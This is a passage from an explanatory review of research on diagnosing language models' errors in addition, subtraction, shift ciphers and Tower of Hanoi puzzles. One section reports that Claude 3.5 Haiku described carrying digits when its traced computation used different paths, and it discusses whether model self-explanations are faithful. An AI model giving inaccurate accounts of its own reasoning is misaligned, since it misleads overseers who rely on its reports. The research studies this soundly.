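The model adds by moving forward around each circle. For 36 + 59, it starts at 6 on the ten-step circle and moves nine steps to 5. On the hundred-step circle, it moves 59 steps from 36 to 95. Together, the two positions give the answer, 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this representation by replacing its activations for a number with a reconstruction built only from the nine quantities. The reconstruction raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2 units, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 6.1 for nine quantities chosen by a standard statistical method. They could not isolate the step that combines the two positions. The evidence was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which may also use other methods.

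Rotation and partial rules may be two descriptions of the same mechanism, since a neuron that responds to every even result is detecting a position on the two-step circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that take part in addition. Consistent with this idea, they fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one circle.

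### Separate neurons for each digit

The school method treats each column separately, and some models do something similar. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in just one column. They then replaced these neurons' activity during one sum with their activity during another. For example, they ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 but gave the neurons for the units column the activity they had during 261 + 512 = 773. If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573.

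The table shows how often the answer changed exactly as predicted, over 200 pairs of additions.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

In the largest model, most swaps did not produce the predicted answer, but its probability rose much more than that of any other mixture of digits from the two sums, so the neurons do seem specialised. The groups were also large. In Llama-3-8B, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

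None of these sums involved carrying, so Baeumel and colleagues tested that separately. They ran 347 + 231 again, but replaced the units neurons' activity with their activity from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12. The answer would become 582 if these neurons also controlled the carry, and 572 if they controlled only the digit. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582, which suggests that another part of the model handles carries. Of all these findings, this one comes closest to showing where a classic bug could arise. If that other part failed while the digit neurons kept working, the model would write 752 for 347 + 415 instead of 762, as a pupil who never carries would.

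### A model's false account of its own method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59, and describes two paths that work at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

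The model also used the same memorised fact in text that contains no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

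The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how it produced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They explain the mismatch by proposing that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that rewarded correct predictions.

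An investigator can't treat a model's explanation of its answer like what a pupil says while thinking aloud. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the general point that a model computes its explanation separately, after giving the answer, and that nothing guarantees a link between the two computations. Collecting more transcripts can't show whether they are linked.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable to self-explanations, but by a different standard. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and argues that models' explanations do this. By this standard, Claude's account of carrying is quite good, since it predicts the right answer to every sum that Claude gets right, but it would mislead someone trying to predict Claude's errors.

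### An error that looks like a dropped carry

Each of these mechanisms should fail differently. The predictions in the table are inferences from the findings and use 36 + 59 = 95 as the example.

| Mechanism | Likely kind of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many partial rules | An answer that shares several properties with the correct one | 93, which is odd and about the right size |
| Positions on circles | Right on the small circles, wrong on the large one | 85 or 105 |
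| Separate digit neurons | One wrong digit, or a missing carry | 94 or 85 |
| Rough size and last digit | Right last digit, wrong tens | 85 or 105 |

The answer 85 fits three of the four mechanisms. Claude's two paths, for instance, would produce it if the estimate came out at 89 instead of 92, because the nearest number ending in 5 would then be 85. A pupil who forgot to carry would also write 85.

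Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number as the answer to an addition problem, it was exactly 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too large in 27.9%. Dropped carries don't seem to have caused the first group of errors, although they would also make an answer 10 too small. A carry is needed only when the units digits add up to 10 or more, as they do in 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If dropped carries were the cause, every sum in the first group would have needed a carry, but they found that such sums were no more common there than among GPT-J's other errors. The group must have contained more than 400 sums, enough to make such a large difference obvious.

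They found a better explanation in the scores that GPT-J gives to possible answers. The scores peak every ten numbers, so the answers 10 above and 10 below the correct one also score highly. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers that are 10 too small are more common than answers that are 10 too large.

This explanation came from examining the model's internal computation. But the sums and the model's wrong answers alone were enough to reject the hypothesis that it drops the carry, because the problems it got wrong didn't match those that dropping the carry would affect.

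None of the four mechanisms explains the misaligned numbers that Bie and colleagues found in much longer sums, because the internal studies used short numbers, most of which fit into a single token.

### The missing minus sign

Subtraction is a harder case. Jobanputra and colleagues tested eight pretrained models, which had not yet received the further training that turns them into chat assistants. Nearly all could subtract a smaller number from a larger one. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B scored nearly perfectly on these problems but below 5% when the answer was negative. Writing the problem as −*b* + *a* instead of *a* − *b* made little difference, so the difficulty seems to be producing a negative answer.

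The table gives accuracy on problems with a negative result for the three models that Jobanputra and colleagues also probed, and for OLMo-2-13B.

| Model | Correct | Correct apart from the sign | Correct, with five examples | Correct apart from the sign, with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 33.5% | 31.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 96.4% |
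| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7% | 95.6% | 19.0% | 99.1% |

Without worked examples in the prompt, only OLMo-2-13B showed a clear pattern of leaving out the sign. The other three models usually got the size of the answer wrong too. With five examples, they nearly always got the size right, and the missing sign became their main error.

A model that answers 38 − 52 with 14 resembles a pupil with Smaller-From-Larger, but that pupil works column by column and would write 26. OLMo-2-13B got the size right on numbers up to 999, so it wasn't doing that. At least three other explanations remain:

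- The model works out −14 and fails to write the sign.
- It finds the difference between the two numbers and never works out a sign.
- It notices that the second number is larger and swaps the two.

All three produce the same answer to every problem.

Jobanputra and colleagues therefore trained probes on the final layer of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to tell whether the result should be positive or negative. The probes were right at least 99% of the time in all three models. The researchers concluded that the models represent the sign internally but often fail to output it, which is the first explanation.

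The probes show that the information is available just before the model writes its answer, but this result is compatible with all three explanations. The sign of *a* − *b* depends only on which number is larger, so if the activations still contain the approximate size of each number, a simple probe can compare the two itself. A model that swaps the numbers must also detect which is larger, so a probe would succeed there too.

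An intervention could distinguish between the two explanations. The investigator would find the direction in the activations that separates positive from negative results, push the activations for 38 − 52 further towards the negative side, and see whether the model now writes −14. Jobanputra and colleagues did not report such an experiment, but they found that the chat versions of the same eight models scored between 88% and 100% on these problems. Further training evidently taught the models to write the sign, but it may have either connected an existing internal sign to the output or added a missing step.

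### Reading the right answer behind a wrong one

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) asked whether a model that gives a wrong answer also contains the right one. They used Gemma-2-2B, which writes one digit at a time. On 319,972 additions with totals below 1,000, it made 3,329 errors, and all but one had the wrong hundreds digit.

They selected 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, and recorded its activations just before it wrote the hundreds digit. They trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were more than 90% accurate. A probe that detected only the model's digit would give the correct one in about half of these sums. To reach 90%, a probe must also give the correct digit in at least four out of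 five of the sums the model got wrong.

Sun and colleagues considered whether the probes might be doing the addition themselves. Other probes could read the digits of both numbers from the fifth layer, mostly with at least 95% accuracy, but probes for the answer did well only in much later layers. If the answer probes were doing the addition, they should have done well as soon as the digits were readable. A similar check would have been useful for the sign probes too. Sun and colleagues still cautiously concluded that the later layers contain partial and noisy information about the answer, which the probes learn to clean up.

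A pupil with Borrow-From-Zero has no correct answer anywhere in the working, so Gemma-2-2B's errors seem more like slips than bugs. However, the model has difficulty correcting them. Sun and colleagues used a probe to detect likely errors as the model worked through word problems, and prompted it to redo those steps. The model corrected at most 12% of the 178 errors the probe caught.

Wen and colleagues proposed an explanation for why both the right and wrong digits can be read from the activations. In Qwen3-4B, the activations form ten clusters, one for each digit the model might write. Correct answers lie near the centre of a cluster, while errors tend to lie in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. An activation between the clusters for 3 and 4 contains traces of both digits, so one probe can learn to read the digit the model writes and another the digit it should have written. This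 fits their view that the model estimates the carry slightly inaccurately. They also read the column total and the estimated carry from the activations and used both to check the model's digit, correcting many of its errors.

### When errors and internal evidence agree

Errors and internal evidence are most convincing together when the errors suggest a specific mechanism and an investigator then finds it in the model. In an earlier study, Baeumel had inferred from the errors of small models that they look only one column ahead. Baeumel and colleagues later studied Gemma-2-9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. When the model was about to write the hundreds digit, they found a large group of neurons for that digit, a smaller group for the tens, and none for the units. A model built this way would have to guess the hundreds digit whenever the tens digits add up to 9. The agreement isn't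 perfect, because the earlier study used a different Gemma model and the search for neurons used only sums without carries.

Internal evidence can also show which step of a procedure has failed. Llama-3.1-8B often answers incorrectly when asked questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), it is always right when the starting month's number plus the number of months added is 12 or less, but it is right only 36.3% of the time across all totals up to 96. These errors could come from faulty addition or from a failure to convert the total back into a month.

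Feucht and colleagues separated errors in addition from errors in converting the total to a month by moving the model's internal result from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. For a question about the month twenty months after October, the model should then write 30, because October is month 10. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, it still wrote the correct total in 63% of these interventions. So in most of these cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month, such as 30 to June.

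When the two kinds of evidence conflict, an investigator has to ask what each one measured. A probe shows what information can be read from a model's activations, but not how the model uses them, so the explanation for the missing minus sign remains unsettled.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition and used them to find circles in the model's activations. They then moved the activations around those circles while the model answered questions about months, and its answers shifted to the predicted months. The probes had never been trained on months, so they probably hadn't just learned to solve the problem themselves.

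Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work from the company behind it, reports that the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to change the answers. An intervention that strong may put the model into a state it never reaches by itself. If so, the result shows what the model can do with the circles but not how much it normally relies on them.

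## Reading an AI system's errors outside arithmetic

Brown and Burton could list the bugs of subtraction because schools teach a standard method and each bug changes it slightly. Most tasks people give AI systems have no standard method. A puzzle may have many acceptable solutions, and a model may recall an answer, work it out, or do some of both. An investigator can still predict which problems each kind of process should get wrong and compare the predictions with the model's errors. The diagnosis will be less specific than a bug because it usually won't predict the exact wrong answer.

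### Recall and counting in a cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and the reader decodes it by moving each letter three places back. The method is the same for all 25 shifts, but people use some much more than others. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12.

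Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better on common tasks and on problems with probable answers, even when probability has no bearing on which answer is correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Mistakes in counting would have produced misspelt words, not a fluent sentence about something else. GPT-4's decoding accuracy was 51% when the original message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable.

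Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used single words to separate the processes that might be at work. The words had seven letters and ranged from common ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 decoded 100 words at each of five levels of probability, for every shift from 1 to 25, and wrote out each letter before giving the whole word. The possible processes predict different results:

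- *Exact steps.* The model gets every word right at every shift.
- *Noisy steps.* The model counts through the alphabet and sometimes miscounts, so accuracy falls as the count gets longer. If it can count in either direction, a shift of 25 is as easy as a shift of 1, and 13 is the hardest.
- *Recall.* Accuracy is highest at 13, the most common shift.
- *Preference for probable answers.* Common words do better than nonsense.

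GPT-4's results showed signs of all of these except exact steps. Accuracy fell as the shift rose to 12 and recovered as it approached 25, with a jump at 13. At that shift, accuracy ranged from 26% for nonsense to 70% for common words. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

The jump at 13 that looks like recall may have another cause. GPT-4 sometimes counted the right number of places in the wrong direction. With a shift of 22, for instance, the quickest way to decode an A is to go forward four places to E, but going back four gives W. At the shifts Prabhakar and colleagues examined, from 20 to 23, the wrong letters clustered where this mistake would put them. At a shift of 13, moving 13 places in either direction leads to the same letter, so accuracy could rise there without any recall.

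GPT-4's written steps help to settle the matter. The table gives the number of words out of 100.

| Words | Shift | Every letter right in the steps | Final answer right | Final answer right after a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Common | 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Nonsense | 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4's steps were less accurate with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4, as expected if it was counting, but its final answers were more accurate. With common words, it could have corrected a wrong letter by guessing the word, for example by answering STAY after steps that gave S, T, A and Z. It could not have guessed nonsense words this way, yet it recovered 19 of them with a shift of 13 and only one with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had a second, memorised route from the coded word to the answer. Since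 the nonsense words are unlikely to appear in its training text, it had probably memorised which letters the shift pairs, such as A with N, rather than whole words.

Later tests on other models found similar errors. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes GPT-4o's attempt to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o wrote "ranker zlmqwe", replacing a nonsense word with an English word that also starts with "ra". In *CipherBank* (2025), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 often came close to the original text without matching it exactly, which is consistent with occasional errors in individual steps. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that better instructions raised accuracy most at uncommon shifts, perhaps because the instructions explained how to continue past the end of the alphabet. All of these models date from 2024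 or early 2025, and newer ones may not show a peak in accuracy at a shift of 13.

### A collapse of reasoning or a faulty test

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a diagnosis of reasoning models that other researchers soon disputed. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. The researchers tested them on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder by adding pieces. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

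The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size they also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason.

In a reply written within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests:

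- *Impossible problems.* In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the test counted these cases as failures.
- *Length.* At about ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Models sometimes stopped early and explained that the full list would be too long.
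- *Format.* When asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded. Lawsen acknowledged having run too few trials for a firm result.

The programs are weak evidence about reasoning, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and a model could recall one. Like some pupils, a model may also be able to state a method it can't carry out reliably.

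In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, well before a model would run out of space for its output. A model that stopped early to save space would produce a correct but unfinished list of moves, not an illegal move. Some models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

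These replies rule out length as the whole explanation, but they don't show that reasoning collapses. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are, and never recovers from an error.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

On a graph, a constant slip rate per move would look like a collapse between five and eight disks, although the model is just as good at each move as it was in smaller puzzles. A constant rate doesn't explain everything, since it predicts that the first error will come at about the same point in all large puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

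Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so they concluded that the difficulty lay partly in its reasoning. But slips add up over many short requests as they do in one long answer. If the model slipped on 1% of moves, it would fail all of ten attempts at eight disks about 45% of the time.

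Their results for River Crossing were very different from Apple's. When given only solvable problems, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pieces is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

To separate the explanations, an investigator can give the system positions from the middle of a large puzzle and ask for the next move from each one many times. Because each answer is a single move, the length of the full solution doesn't matter and errors can't build up. As with repeated sums, slips will vary between attempts, while a consistent fault will recur at the same positions.

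Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, ran this test and included the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step. A majority vote among several attempts removes most errors of this kind.

Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a row have to swap ends, gave a different result. On the larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were almost always right at most steps but wrong more than half the time at a few. Voting didn't help, because the models repeatedly produced the same wrong move. Asking for several moves ahead worked better, since a bad move soon leads to a contradiction that the model can detect. This raised the largest puzzle o4-mini solved from 11 pieces of each colour to 13.

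The same drop in accuracy can therefore come from slips that add up in one puzzle and from consistent errors at a few positions in another. Neither is a general collapse of reasoning. Newer models may also behave differently. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found nearly optimal plans for rearranging stacks of blocks, and its working grew steadily longer as the plans became more complex.

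### Comparing animals and machines by their errors

Psychologists who study animals also have to infer a process from behaviour, and their subjects can't explain themselves. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a many-to-one problem, because several different processes can produce the same behaviour. Researchers usually check only whether an animal or machine succeeds at a task. The paper recommends looking instead for *signatures*, which are characteristic errors, biases and limits that fit some explanations and not others. The wrong digits that a bug produces are one example.

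The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a study in which children aged 6 to 10 and AI systems did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were better at tasks such as keeping track of hidden objects. These results don't show why the AI systems failed. In another study, Battaglia and colleagues built a simplified simulation of physics to explain how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. It reproduced people's illusions and biases as well as their correct judgements, which is better evidence that people run a similar simulation than a match on correct judgements alone.

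A failure is a useful signature only if it comes from the ability being tested. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* cites a study of 200 pheasant chicks in which differences in solving foraging problems seemed to reflect motivation rather than ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* warns that incidental demands of a task can hide a language model's abilities. For example, a test of planning adds an incidental demand if it requires the model to write out a thousand moves without a mistake.

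In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that signature testing can fully overcome the many-to-one problem, and notes that some good earlier studies already used it to narrow the explanations. The doubt is justified, because half-learned borrowing and half-learned equal additions can produce identical errors on every problem.

### Measuring whether two systems err on the same problems

To compare two systems, an investigator can count how often they are both right or both wrong. Some agreement will happen by chance. If a pupil and a model each get 80 of 100 problems right and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so they agree on 68%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

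κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the pupil and the model are both wrong on 15 problems, they agree on 90%, and κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same problems.

A high κ doesn't show that two systems use the same process, because some problems are harder for everyone. Smaller-From-Larger and Borrow-No-Decrement have a κ of 1 because they produce wrong answers on the same problems, so the investigator also has to compare the wrong digits.

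Pushkin and Abbé compared models by where their errors fell in Checkers Jumping. They used the total variation distance,

*D* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of each model's errors that occur at step *i*. If one model makes half its errors at step 20 and half at step 40, and another makes half at step 40 and half at step 60, *D* is 0.5. The distance between different models was much larger than the variation within any one model's results, so the hard steps depend largely on the model and not only on the puzzle. An investigator therefore can't assume that a list of one model's errors will apply to another.

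### When a model may be copying human errors

Language models learn from text that includes pupils' mistakes and teachers' lists of common errors. A model might write 26 for 52 − 38 because it has learned that people often do, without following the steps that lead a child to that answer. A system that hasn't learned from such text can also match human errors for other reasons. In *No Plan, Yet Human* (2026), a robotics model that reacts to its situation without planning predicted people's failures on a clinical test of planning.

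Imitation can't easily explain errors that people don't make. McCoy and colleagues warned that tests designed for people may reveal only what models and people have in common, so they looked for errors that a system trained to predict text would be expected to make. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, but when there were 29 it also answered 30, a number that appears more often in text. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how people convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6 rather than 490.2, though a person working on paper would find the two calculations about equally hard.

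Knowing how developers trained a model doesn't settle whether it is copying. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out that a system can learn one ability while training for another, so a model could learn to subtract because subtracting helps it predict text about subtraction. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify the claim further.

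In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks critics who call a performance mere imitation to say in advance what measurable result would change their minds. They must also accept the same evidence from a person or an animal. Gilestro discusses successes, but the same conditions are reasonable for errors. Children also learn procedures from other people's examples, as VanLehn assumed in the Sierra program, so learning from examples can't by itself count against a machine.

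One test uses problems on which copying and following a procedure lead to different results. Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. On their turn, the observers rolled the nearest ball, although the one they had seen moved was further away. A bee that merely copied would have chosen the same ball as the demonstrator.

A subtraction in base eight could serve the same purpose for a language model that seems to have Borrow-No-Decrement. Each column is worth eight times the one to its right, so borrowing adds eight to a digit instead of ten. The correct answer to 52 − 37 is 13. A model that applies the bug in base eight will add eight to the 2, subtract 7 to get 3, subtract 3 from 5 to get 2, and write 23. If it repeats the error pupils make in base ten, it will add ten to the 2 instead and write 25.

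An answer of 23 would be evidence that the model isn't copying a familiar wrong answer, but it could still be imitating a pupil's rule. The models that Chen and colleagues tested could sometimes apply a simulated pupil's mal-rule to a new problem when asked to. The investigator should therefore ask for the correct answer, without mentioning pupils or mistakes, and use several new problems. If the model keeps making the same error, it is probably following the faulty rule itself, wherever it learned it. Finding out whether it carries out the rule in the same steps as a child would require interventions on its internal activity and better evidence of the child's steps than the child's answers provide.
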